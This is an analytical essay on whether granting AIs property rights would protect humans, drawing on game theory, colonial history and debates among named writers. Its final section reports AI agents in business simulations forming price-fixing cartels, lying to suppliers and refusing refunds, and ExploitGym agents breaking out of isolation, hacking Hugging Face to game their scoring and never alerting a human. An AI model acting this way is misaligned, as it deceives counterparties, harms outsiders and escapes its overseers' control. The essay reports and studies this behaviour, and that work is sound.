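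Assadi also suggested that AIs might work and save because they want to retire, just as some people work very hard for ten years in the hope of spending the rest of their lives on a yacht. Filan replied that people retire because they age and get worse at their jobs, and that a company would rather build an AI that never wanted to stop. Assadi largely agreed, though he thought an AI looking forward to retirement might work harder. He did not want his argument to depend on this possibility.

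### If AIs stop becoming obsolete

Filan suggested that AI progress might end, because AI designers could eventually get as much out of each atom of matter as physics allows. Assadi thought that was a long way off, and that an AI could become obsolete even then, because much economic progress comes from better ways of organising companies and because fashions change. He recalled a craze for animal-shaped rubber wristbands when he was 12. The AIs best at making those might not be best at making whatever came next.

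A known end to progress could undermine the norm of respecting property long before that end arrived. Suppose everyone knew that the tenth generation of AIs would be the last to improve on its predecessors. That generation would not fear becoming obsolete, so it could rob everybody who no longer worked. The ninth generation would expect to lose its savings whatever it did, so it would gain nothing by sparing the older AIs and the humans. The eighth would reason the same way about the ninth, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. It fails if no generation can be sure it is the last, and changing fashions could be enough to keep AIs unsure.

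Upgrades are a more immediate problem. If engineers can keep improving an existing AI, it may never become useless, and would then belong in the bottom rows of the table. Assadi asked why people could not be upgraded too. Filan answered that engineers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas human brains did not evolve to be, and that emulating a brain would not change this. He admitted this was speculative, since AIs had so far been getting bigger and harder to understand.

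Assadi thought humans might keep up for a very long time, which he found more appealing than retirement. But humans who kept up could earn wages and would need his argument less. It is meant to protect people who cannot or will not change, and they would be less safe if AIs could be upgraded indefinitely.

Assadi replied that even if the strongest AIs did not fear becoming obsolete, they might still depend on weaker ones that did. Filan imagined that the strongest AIs made up 60% of the workforce and weaker AIs the other 40%. If the strongest AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might refuse to work or demand more pay because they could no longer count on keeping their savings.

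Even a small pay rise could cost more than the robbery gained. Suppose all wealth is worth five years of output, so that the 1% owned by humans is worth 5% of one year's output. If the weaker AIs earn 40% of output and demand 5% more pay, the extra wages cost 2% of output every year. After two and a half years, the robbers have paid out more than they took. If the weaker AIs demand only 0.5% more pay, this takes 25 years.

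Filan objected that the strongest AIs might rob the weaker ones as well, and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Americans conquering Alaska could not fill it with copies of themselves, so conquest would be more tempting for AIs. Assadi answered that computers are much easier to destroy than land. Weaker AIs expecting an attack could threaten to blow up the data centre they ran on, which would leave nothing to steal. Filan thought that owners would protect computers better as they became more valuable. Assadi replied that people protect each computer less carefully now than when computers filled a locked room. Both treated the question as open.

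Assadi also argued that the economy might always need small, cheap AIs for simple, repetitive jobs. If the strongest AIs killed those workers, they would have to build replacements. This is a good reason not to kill them, but it does not show that the workers could strike successfully. Whoever built the replacements could try to design them not to save, fear robbery or care what happened to humans. The threat of a strike protects humans only if the weaker AIs are independent and hard to replace.

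### Wages as a reason to align AIs

Assadi says Salib and Goldstein take the level of alignment as fixed, whereas he thinks property rights would improve it. If an AI could keep its wages, the company that made it would recover the cost of training it only if the AI chose to pay the money back. Assadi thinks only an aligned AI would do that, so companies would have to learn to align AIs to make a profit.

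Filan asked whether companies would have an even stronger reason if AIs had no rights, because the AIs might then revolt. Assadi replied that a revolt would harm everyone, and the company that caused it would suffer only part of that harm. He mentioned Nat Turner's rebellion of 1831, after which Virginia's legislature debated whether slavery was too dangerous to continue. Somebody compared slavery to tiger farming, which might make the farmer money but endangers the neighbours.

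For example, suppose better training would cost a company $5 billion and prevent $100 billion of expected damage from a revolt. If the company would suffer only 1% of that damage, the training would save it only $1 billion, so the investment would be worthwhile for society but not for the company. If the training also persuaded the AI to hand over $6 billion that it would otherwise have kept, the company would pay for the training.

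This incentive rewards a narrow kind of alignment. A company would profit from an AI that handed over its wages even if the AI harmed other people, as one of O'Keefe and colleagues' "AI henchmen" might. An AI that planned to rebel later could also hand over its wages while it was weak. Assadi thought it would be easy to train a model like Claude to give most of its wages to Anthropic. Filan suspected that the training would be easy partly because Claude was still poor at staying on course for more than a couple of hours.

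Assadi asked whether Filan would predict that such training would become very difficult once AIs could do tasks that take people ten hours. Filan said that six months was a more likely threshold, but declined to make a firm prediction because a more capable AI might be pursuing a long-term plan. Estimates by METR, a research organisation that measures AIs by the length of task they can complete, had passed ten hours by May 2026. This did not settle the question, because AIs still had no wages of their own to hand over.

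Filan also asked whether the proposal might make alignment counterproductive. Assadi's argument requires AIs not to hate humans, and an AI with random goals would probably have no particular feelings about them. An AI trained to care about human values might go wrong in a more dangerous way. Assadi thought this was plausible. He said an AI that only wanted money for paperclips might be safer in one respect than one that had absorbed human hostility towards China. He still favoured alignment, because it seemed to be working and people want their own values to last. A company would also have to train an AI to follow instructions before the AI could do useful work.

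Filan's other worry was that the plan might amount to a pause on building AIs. If training an AI is expensive and the AI keeps what it earns, companies have little reason to make one. In AXRP's episode *44* (2025), Filan had discussed with Peter Salib whether companies could profitably make AIs with rights. Society might still gain, for instance if a free AI invented cancer treatments and sold them, but the benefits would go to everyone who bought the treatments rather than to the company that paid for the training.

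Assadi compared training to a signing bonus. But he understood that training accounts for roughly half of a model's lifetime cost, and he doubted that any employer had ever paid half of someone's total compensation as a signing bonus. He agreed that the comparison did not solve the problem.

His main answer was that companies would go on building AIs as long as they could align them well enough to get their money back. The proposal would then pause development only if alignment turned out to be hard. This is consistent with his aim, because AIs that are hard to align are the ones he would least like companies to build. Governments that feared falling behind other countries might not accept the proposal, since those countries could go on treating AIs as company property.

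As a compromise, Assadi suggested that the law could require AIs to give their makers part of their wages, or let companies own a share of each AI. Filan thought that something like a 10% tax made sense. At that rate, if a model cost $1 billion to train, its copies would together have to earn $10 billion before the company broke even. Companies would build fewer AIs under such a law, but the ones they did build would be high earners with a lot to lose, as Assadi's argument about robbery requires.

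Filan found the plan to align AIs so that they gave away their wages less convincing. A company that could do that could presumably make its AIs do whatever else it wanted, so humans would not need property rights for protection. Assadi agreed that his proposal would be much less useful if alignment were certain to last. He expected the first advanced AIs to be easy to align, but thought their values would drift as people copied some AIs more than others and as the AIs changed. Property rights would then gradually replace alignment as the main protection for humans.

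This handover could fail because alignment is supposed to pay for itself by making AIs willing to give their wages to their makers. AIs that gave away all their wages would have no savings when their values began to drift, and humans would still own nearly everything. The first generation of AIs that no longer wanted to please its makers would be in the position of the king's poor subjects. A compulsory tax avoids this because the AIs keep the rest of their pay, but the larger the tax, the less a company gains by making its AIs want to pay.

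## Whether AIs could exclude humans from their property system

Assadi's argument works only if AIs would see the robbery of humans as a danger to themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs would not. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they say that humans would not benefit even if many AIs traded with each other and enforced property law.

Three questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether AIs could make agreements that humans cannot join. The second is whether AIs would draw the boundary of their property law between themselves and humans rather than somewhere else. The third is whether AIs that had started out under human law would find it difficult to draw that boundary.

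### Hens and mice

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs could rob humans and still respect each other's property "without any tension or contradiction", just as a farmer can take his hen's eggs without anyone thinking him a thief. Human law already treats animals this way. It protects pets and some ecosystems because people value them, but nobody thought the dodo had a claim to its island. Yudkowsky and Soares add that until fairly recently, people often ignored the property of humans from other cultures too.

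How much onlookers can learn about an AI from seeing it rob a human depends on which other AIs would do the same. Suppose 10% of AIs are cheats that would betray an AI partner, and all of them would also rob humans. The other 90% are honest with AIs, but some of them would rob humans too. The table gives the chance that an AI seen robbing a human is a cheat.

| Share of honest AIs that would rob humans | Chance that an AI which robs a human is a cheat |
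|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 5% | 69% |

If every AI robs humans, a robbery doesn't make the robber look worse than anyone else, and the farmer in the hen example is in this position. If hardly any honest AI would do it, a robbery ruins the robber's reputation, as Assadi expects. Both situations can last, because in each of them an AI does best by doing what other honest AIs do. The hen example therefore describes a boundary that people drew thousands of years ago, and it doesn't show how AIs that began by respecting human property would come to draw one. The first robbers would suffer the most damage to their reputations, but if many AIs started together, for instance after a change in the law, each would suffer less.

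Yudkowsky and Soares also ask readers to imagine a city that gives all its big decisions to ordinary mice, which choose by running across a board with options written on it. By law, the mice own most of the city, and its human residents must use this property for the mice's benefit. This arrangement is so far from stable that one can predict the mice will end up with little or no real power, though not when the revolution will happen or what form of government will come next.

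This describes the first years of an AI economy well, when humans would own nearly everything. It fits Assadi's later period less well, since he expects AIs to own most property by then. Humans do sometimes respect a small holding set aside for an animal. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley, who died in 2007, left $12 million in trust for her dog. A judge cut this to $2 million, which still paid for a comfortable life. The dog kept that money only because people like dogs and courts enforce wills.

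### Whether AIs could make deals that humans cannot join

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds, build a joint successor, or redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. This could take a lot of work, but agreements that nobody can break would be worth it. Humans could not take part because they could not design a trustworthy mind or tell an honest proposal from a swindle.

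The idea of trust through inspection has some mathematics behind it. Suppose two AIs agree to leave each other's property alone, with payoffs like those in Salib and Goldstein's model: each gets 3 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both break it, but if only one breaks it, that AI gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Breaking the agreement gives an AI a higher payoff whatever the other does, so two strangers who meet once will both break it.

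Now suppose each AI hands its decision to a short computer program, and each program can read the other before acting. One AI submits a program that keeps the agreement if the other program is identical to it, and breaks it otherwise. The other AI does best by submitting the same text, which earns it 3, while any other text earns at most 1. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

Requiring the programs' text to match exactly is fragile, since one extra space would prevent the agreement. A more reliable program keeps the agreement unconditionally 1% of the time. Otherwise, it runs a copy of the other program and does what the copy does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain stops after 100 runs on average and always ends in a decision to keep the agreement. A program that always cheats would get 5 against this program in 1% of cases and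 1 in the rest, an average of 1.04.

This result does not obviously exclude humans. A person cannot publish her brain, but she could publish a program and give it control of her savings. She would have to trust whoever wrote it, the weakness Yudkowsky and Soares point to.

The result also has little bearing on today's AIs, because no short program governs what they do. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers in a neural network, and Guive Assadi thinks such networks are "opaque even to themselves". He isn't sure that AIs could gain much by showing each other these numbers, since people can scan human brains too. Filan thought AIs would have a larger advantage, because engineers can record everything that went into training an AI and look at every artificial neuron.

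An AI could also test a partner without understanding it. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi said that before starting a business with someone, he would love to simulate that person in a thousand situations to see whether they would commit fraud. A thousand random trials have a 63% chance of catching a partner that cheats in one situation out of a thousand, but almost no chance of catching one that cheats only when it receives a secret signal or that can tell it is in a simulation.

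The pessimists have drawn attention to this problem. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic gave an AI secret instructions during training. The AI kept them hidden when researchers evaluated it. MIRI takes this as evidence that humans cannot verify what an AI wants, but it is also some evidence that AIs would struggle to verify what other AIs want.

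Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that much cleverer AIs will find better methods. That is plausible, but the timing matters. If AIs learned to read each other's minds while humans still controlled the laboratories, people might be able to use the same methods to find out which AIs were safe.

### Why rational AIs might still fail to agree

Even perfectly rational agents can fail to reach a bargain because of the two obstacles Assadi expects AIs to face, which are secrets and promises that cannot be made binding.

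Suppose two AIs dispute a power grid worth 100, and a fight would cost each of them 10. The AI that holds the grid is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of winning a fight, or weak, with a 20% chance. Only that AI knows which. The least it will accept to give up the grid without a fight is 70 if it is strong and 10 if it is weak.

The challenger could offer 70, which would guarantee peace and leave it with 30. If it offers 10 instead, half the time it keeps 90, and half the time it has to fight a strong holder, a war worth only 10 to it. That averages 50, so the challenger makes the low offer and accepts an even chance of war. If the challenger had known the holder was strong, both sides would have done better with a deal than with war. A strong holder could prove its strength by showing its weapons, but that might teach the challenger how to defeat them.

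Promises are hard to trust when power is shifting. An AI that expects to be twice as strong next year has a reason to reopen this year's agreement, and its rival knows that. AIs could try to solve this with what Assadi calls a treaty bot, an AI that the parties design together to enforce their agreement. He points out that one party could secretly build in a weakness, and that less capable parties might be unable to design or inspect the bot. In 2010, Shulman proposed joint inspection teams for emulations, with elaborate precautions against such sabotage.

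Weaker parties would have trouble inspecting treaty bots, and this affects where the boundary would fall. If only those who can inspect a treaty bot could join the treaty, the boundary would separate skilled inspectors from everyone else. Many older or cheaper AIs would then be outside it with the humans, which would give those AIs a reason to oppose it.

Humans may not be safe even if AIs have trouble trusting each other, because rivals can rob a third party without much mutual trust. In 1884 and 1885, representatives of 14 states met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. No African government took part. The states remained rivals, and most of them later fought in the First World War, on opposite sides. Assadi is probably right that AIs will not coordinate perfectly, but a coalition against humans might need no more coordination than European governments managed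 in the 19th century.

### Amazon and the ice-cream seller

AIs might coordinate imperfectly but still so much better than humans that there would be no point in including us. Filan suggested on AXRP that AIs might see humans much as we see ants. Grace had pointed out that humans, unlike ants, can talk to the AIs, but AIs might develop a form of organisation as far beyond us as the joint-stock company is beyond an ant. We might be able to follow an instruction to sweep the floor and still miss everything that made the AIs' economy valuable.

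Assadi answered with the example of someone who sells ice cream on a beach. The seller doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or its software, and might not after ten years of lessons, but Amazon does not take his ice cream. Filan summarised the principle: people take part in commerce at whatever level they can understand, and miss out on the fancier levels. Assadi agreed, provided that both parties come from the same system of property rights.

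The example shows that a very sophisticated organisation can live under the same law as a very simple one, but not why the law protects the simple one. Amazon would gain almost nothing by stealing the ice cream, and a government it doesn't control would punish the theft. If Amazon wanted the beach and also ran the courts and the police, the seller's understanding of what a sale is would not protect him.

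Filan thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already discovered every major method of coordination. Assadi's argument can still hold if more remain to be discovered. If several leaps in coordination remain, AIs that have made one of them will worry about those that make the next. Exactly one remaining leap would be a problem for the argument, because the AIs that made it would have no more advanced AIs to fear. Filan considered that about as unlikely as there being none left.

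They then considered what such a leap might be. One candidate was for AIs to merge their minds, which Yudkowsky and Soares also mention, but Assadi couldn't see the use of it. Another was acausal coordination, in which two parties cooperate without communicating. For example, two strangers in different galaxies might each be able to do something the other would value. If each can predict that the other will help only if helped in return, both may decide to help.

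Assadi accepted this for parties who know enough about each other to run a simulation, and he thought humans could take part in it too. He rejected bargaining with beings one knows nothing about, because one can always invent another being that wants the opposite and will punish the bargain. Filan replied that some beings are more likely than others. He said we might reason about civilisations that evolved much as ours did, and that few of those would have a motive to punish cooperation.

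They did not settle this. Filan admitted he could not name the next leap, and argued instead that one had happened before and might happen again. Assadi found that "pretty reasonable" but gave four replies. There might be no further leap. A leap might not matter among parties already under the same law, like Amazon and the ice-cream seller. AIs that did not make the leap would side with the humans out of fear for themselves. And humans might upgrade themselves enough to make the leap too.

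The last reply is the weakest, because Filan had already given reasons to expect that AIs would be easier to upgrade. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* likewise dismisses the idea that people could augment themselves fast enough to compete with superintelligence, unless they first stopped developing AI.

### Why the line might fall between AIs and humans

An online critic of *The Problem* compared a conspiracy of AIs to one of lawyers and accountants. Those professions write the contracts and could in principle use them to give themselves everything and their clients nothing, but they settle for high fees and some protection from competition, which is much safer. When others objected that AIs would be far more powerful than lawyers, the critic replied that power does not determine whom a group picks on, and gave the example that lawyers are not about to dispossess everyone with green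 eyes whose name begins with A.

As another participant pointed out, that would be an unnatural conspiracy, whereas "AIs against humans" is a fairly natural one. AIs and humans differ in their bodies, speed, material needs and perhaps values, and humans could do little to resist. A focal point only has to be obvious to everyone, and the division between AIs and humans is more obvious than most.

Assadi agrees that a line can be natural, but notes that most natural divisions never lead to war, let alone extermination. In his view, wars of extermination usually come from irrational ideology or from attempts to keep a threat credible. He also does not find present AIs alien, and writes that most leading models have values much closer to his than the average person's are. But the behaviour of present models may be a poor guide to what more powerful AIs would do, and the pessimists think training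 produces agreeable behaviour without matching values.

His warning that humans could unite AIs against them by denying them rights draws on the history of slave revolts. In 1804, after Haiti's revolution, its ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained there. The 1805 constitution protected citizens' property but barred white men from owning any, which is close to the exclusion the pessimists fear. But it made an exception for naturalised Germans and Poles, some of whom had deserted to the rebels' side. Who could own property therefore depended on the history of the conflict as well as race, which gives Assadi's proposal some support.

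If a few models run most of the economy, coalitions of humans and AIs become less likely, because copies of one model would probably share its aims. The participants in the MIRI discussion disagreed about how many distinct AIs there would be, and one suggested that copies might still develop selfish aims. The critic expected moderately competent schemers to start early and give themselves away, and proposed identifying models that collude and excluding them from the economy, but this would miss schemers patient enough to wait.

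### The exchange about pigs

Filan challenged Assadi most directly by pointing out that most people eat pork. If the fear of becoming the next victims restrained the strong, Filan argued, people who expected powerful AIs would stop killing pigs in the hope of establishing a norm that the strong spare the weak.

One of Assadi's answers was that humans' interest in pigs is worse for pigs than an unaligned AI's interest in humans would be. Humans want pigs in particular because pigs' bodies make unusually good food, whereas a paperclip-making AI would have no special use for human bodies, and most of the matter humans control is outside their bodies. Filan pointed out that humans need some of that other matter to live, so an AI that took the farmland and power stations would kill people even if it had no use for their bodies.

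Assadi also said that most people have never considered that AIs might one day judge how humans treated the weak, whereas AIs would know from the beginning that more capable AIs were coming. Filan had some evidence that knowing this might not change behavior much. People who work on AI risk think about more powerful minds for a living, and he believed that vegetarians were more common among them than in the general population, but still a minority.

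Assadi's other answer was that animals do not follow the rule themselves. He said wild hogs and cattle sometimes kill people, and chickens would if they were big enough. Filan objected that Assadi's argument did not depend on how humans behave, because it said AIs would spare humans because of what stronger AIs might do to those AIs. Assadi replied that behaviour does matter, and that he would not be at all optimistic about humans carrying out terrorist attacks on AIs.

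Filan and Assadi eventually narrowed the difference to whether a rule was already in force. No agreement against killing has ever covered both pigs and people, so people who eat pork are not breaking one. Filan asked whether Assadi meant that humans would keep such an agreement if it existed. Assadi said he had no idea, though he thought many more people would then be vegetarian. His case against the pig analogy therefore depends on the claim that a group already inside a system is much harder to rob than one that was never in it.

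### Tasmania and Jefferson's plan

Assadi thinks people exaggerate how often powerful societies take everything from weaker ones. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility after the conquest, because local rulers made Mexico easier to govern. Some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. In a story Assadi told on AXRP, the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their fields into pasture, until an adviser named Yelü Chucai persuaded them to collect taxes instead.

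These conquerors spared people who were useful to them. In this story, the Chinese farmers survived because they could pay taxes from their crops, and the Aztec nobles survived because they could help rule others. Humans who no longer worked would not be useful to AIs in either way.

The clearest case Assadi found of a total seizure that benefited those who carried it out was the British colonisation of Tasmania. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier. In his account, its small population gradually lost many technologies and had no authorities the British could negotiate with when they arrived around 1800. Settlers killed many of the inhabitants, and the government moved the survivors to a small island, where most of them died. Assadi stressed that the gap in technology was enormous and that the two peoples had not started out in one property system.

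Assadi's account omits that the colonial government negotiated with Aboriginal Tasmanians and declared that British law protected them. In the early 1830s its agent George Augustus Robinson persuaded most of the surviving groups to leave their land. The government also put up picture boards that showed the authorities hanging a settler for killing an Aboriginal man, but no settler was ever hanged for such a killing. British law did not recognise the Tasmanians' ownership of their land, so Assadi is right that they were outside the property system. But the case also shows that formal legal protection does little when nobody enforces it.

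Filan asked whether the gap between humans and AIs would eventually be as large. Assadi agreed that it would, but expected humans and AIs to have shared a property system for a long time by then. The discussion of Tasmania ended there, without settling how much that shared history would protect humans, which the argument depends on.

The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi because their treaties did not protect them. He argues that Andrew Jackson acted irrationally in expelling them. Thomas Jefferson had earlier encouraged tribes to take up modern farming, which needed perhaps a tenth of the land, and give up the rest. Jackson's breach of the treaties made other tribes distrust American promises and fight harder.

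But the owners who became more fearful were other Native Americans. White landowners did not conclude that their own farms were at risk, and many of them moved onto Cherokee land. The harm to those who broke the treaties came from Native Americans' resistance. If AIs robbed humans, they would likewise suffer little harm unless humans could resist effectively.

In an 1803 letter, Jefferson hoped that influential Native Americans would run up debts at government trading posts and pay them off with land. Assadi described this plan as a "semi-coerced sale" and thought it economically rational, though not necessarily just. AIs that followed this example could acquire nine tenths of the land while leaving human property rights intact. Assadi accepted that humans might suffer a partial loss like this after a war with AIs, and thought such a war much more likely if people denied AIs property.

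### What it costs to expel insiders

The best test of Assadi's claim would be a group that a legal system had fully included and later robbed. In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent on the West Coast, most of them citizens, into camps. Many lost farms and shops or sold them for much less than they were worth. Other Americans went on buying land and starting businesses because they could see that the measure did not apply to them. Congress paid some compensation in 1948 and more in 1988.

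A shared legal system therefore does not always mean that expelling a group will harm the rest of society. In this case, the group was small and easy to distinguish, and most owners were sure whether they belonged to it. All three conditions might hold for humans in an AI economy. The later compensation counts against this conclusion, but the victims and their supporters could vote, sue and lobby for it.

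Assadi offers the career of the German pastor Martin Niemöller as a counterexample. Niemöller at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. He had misjudged how far the discrimination would extend. An AI might likewise doubt that a rule against humans would continue to apply only to humans.

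History therefore gives AIs reasons for both confidence and fear. Excluding a group from a property system is easy when everyone expects the boundary to stay where it is. Starting out in the same legal system as humans would make excluding them harder if it had mixed the two groups' holdings, for example because AIs and humans owned shares in the same companies and lent to each other. Having shared the same courts would be a much smaller obstacle on its own.

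### Whether AI firms and governments would police each other

The critic of *The Problem* expected other AIs to oppose any that wanted to rob humans. If a cat food company decided to conquer the world so that it could make as much cat food as it liked, rivals that spent their money on new flavours would take its customers, and governments that specialise in preventing coups would defeat it. An unaligned AI firm would face the same opposition from other AI firms and from governments with their own AIs.

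The critic conceded that AIs could have a property system that treated humans as farm animals, but thought it would be hard to reach such a system from today's in small steps. The critic thought AIs would more likely make their system as open as possible so that more people would use it, as Bitcoin's designers did.

This is a good argument against a lone robber if the police and the robber are different. Suppose five AI models each run a fifth of the companies and police forces, and each has an independent 10% chance of being willing to join a robbery. The chance that at least three of the five are willing is under 1%. If one model runs everything, the chance is 10%. For five models trained on similar data by similar methods, the chance would be somewhere in between.

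The argument also depends on the police wanting to protect humans. Stopping AIs from robbing each other pays for itself, because AIs produce more when they are secure. Protecting people who produce nothing brings no such return, except by setting a precedent. Another participant therefore expected the incentive to disappear once the AI economy could run without humans. *The Problem* describes how this might happen. An AI that needed more research could build computing clusters and run more copies of itself, and would have no reason to hire people. Working at ten thousand times human speed, it could do about 200 years of thinking in a week.

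The critic thought that humans could hire AIs to look after their interests, as people now hire lawyers, and that even guardians that disliked their clients could watch each other if the client rewarded whichever of them reported a betrayal. A sceptic asked what a client should do when two guardians agreed about everything she could check within three months but disagreed about what would happen in five years. The critic answered that AIs would build up reputations, and that people can eventually check most claims. That would work for routine advice, where a bad guardian's mistakes come to light one at a time, but it would not help with a single irreversible decision, such as whether to let AIs take over the army.

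AIs might also exclude humans without committing a crime that police could stop. One participant imagined AIs voting for taxes on land and property so high that humans died out. For example, a government might take 10% of everyone's wealth each year and pay the money out to whoever had a job. Working AIs would get back slightly more than they paid. Humans without jobs would lose half their savings about every 12 years, even if those savings earned 5% a year. The law would apply to every owner equally and would not mention humans.

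The critic replied that other AIs could later do the same to the AIs that had voted for this tax, and that an AI with large savings and no job would suffer from it just as humans would. The critic argued that strong property rights are stable when nobody can be sure who will hold power later, and when agents either dislike risk or have much to gain from investment, trade and specialisation. The participant asked how much risk aversion this required, how large the gains had to be and how specialised the AIs would be, and suspected that with different answers the humans "just die". The critic replied only that property rights have historically been stronger in larger and more technologically advanced societies, all of which still needed human workers.

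## How AI agents have behaved in markets and around rules, 2025 to 2026

The two camps have argued mostly from economic models and the history of human groups. Since 2025 there has also been some direct evidence, from companies that gave AI agents businesses to run and from tests in which agents attacked other people's systems without permission. These agents owned nothing, so their conduct can't show how an AI with savings would treat human owners. But it is relevant to whether AIs respect claims that nobody is enforcing, and to how readily separate AIs work together in ways that harm others.

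### An AI shopkeeper

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a modified version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, had been running a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop lost money. Claudius once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and employees goaded it into selling them tungsten cubes at a large loss. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius".

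Newer models and tools later made the shop profitable, but it still had legal problems and people could still manipulate it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. By then Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, had put similar machines in other offices. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven of them. The agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and can pay Andon Labs to help with orders and restocking. Within a year of the first shop there were AI-run stores and cafes, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026).

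Defenders of the view expect AIs to enter the economy in roughly this way, a few at a time and paying people to do what the AIs can't. Humans tricked the AI, which is the reverse of what critics fear, but that may only reflect how weak the early models were. Claudius was also trading with money that wasn't its own, so it lost nothing itself on a bad sale.

### Profit, refunds and cartels in a simulated market

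Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, dealing with late deliveries and dishonest suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the main score is an average over five runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in February 2026, and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in July.

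In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 organised a cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied having done so months later in the simulation, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

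Later versions of Claude did not steadily improve. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers, refused refunds and lost to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which used honest tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Altman was citing Andon Labs' results but had an obvious interest in them. Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels, and its testers found no deception, but it performed worse, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

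Twelve days after that post, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the old tactics had returned. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

In July, Opus 5 competed in the Arena against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew their competitors were AIs but not which models. The balances below come from TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site. The numbers of broken truces cover all the runs and come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

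| Model | Final balance | Truces broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 |

Opus 5 also invented competing quotes when it bargained with suppliers, and it paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds across six runs.

AIs that form a price-fixing cartel are making a deal with each other at outsiders' expense, which is a small example of what alignment pessimists expect. The models readily proposed such deals but also broke them, which fits Guive Assadi's expectation that AIs will have trouble trusting each other. Customers still pay the higher price while the cartel lasts.

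It is less clear whether honesty increased earnings. GPT-5.6 Sol broke far fewer truces than Opus 5 and earned slightly more, but Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and did worse. Matthew Barnett thinks people mostly avoid fraud because it tends to fail, and in these simulations it did not fail consistently enough for agents to learn to avoid it.

TechRepublic reported that Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing up products or setting minimum prices. It resembled the "AI henchmen" that O'Keefe and colleagues warned about, which treat breaking the law as one drawback to weigh among others. TechRepublic suggests that an agent with a hard profit target and a weak way of raising problems may learn that ethical limits make no difference to the result. If so,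 stronger enforcement might have changed the agent's behaviour, as Barnett would predict.

The Arena may also make AIs look worse at keeping agreements than they would be in an ordinary market. *Andon Labs*, a reference page on the company's tests of Claude models, quotes instructions saying that less profitable agents may be shut down at the end of the year. Suppose two agents would each finish with $6,000 if they kept a truce, but if one broke it, that agent would finish with $5,500 and the other with $4,000. Breaking the truce would lose an agent $500, but the agent should still break it if it has to finish first to survive. Defenders of the view have in mind an economy where many AIs can prosper at once.

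### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. It meant to keep them isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private database records and code.

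These figures are from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could remove confidential information from their report.

The agents sought Hugging Face's data to find out how OpenAI scored the ExploitGym test, not to make money. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the way the test requires, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in information about the scoring, and 21 in helping other agents or strengthening the group.

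The case is most relevant to whether agents respect other people's property. Many agents recognised that they had no authority to attack Hugging Face. One reasoned that the "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another that kept using stolen access but decided not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. A search of about 1,300 records found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

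The agents took each other's claims more seriously. They named owners for shared files and projects, and an agent could veto a plan or ask the others to wait. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what others had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Other agents ignored requests to wait, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan.

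One agent that had obtained access to an outside cloud service noted that nobody on the board had asked agents to hold off, and concluded that it was free to find out what it could reach with that access. It did not consider the service's owner. This looks like an early version of what Yudkowsky and Soares predicted, that AIs could respect each other's property while taking what belonged to humans. But the board's rules mostly kept agents with a common aim from getting in each other's way. They did not have to settle disputes between AIs that each wanted the same land or money, which is the job Assadi thinks property law would do.

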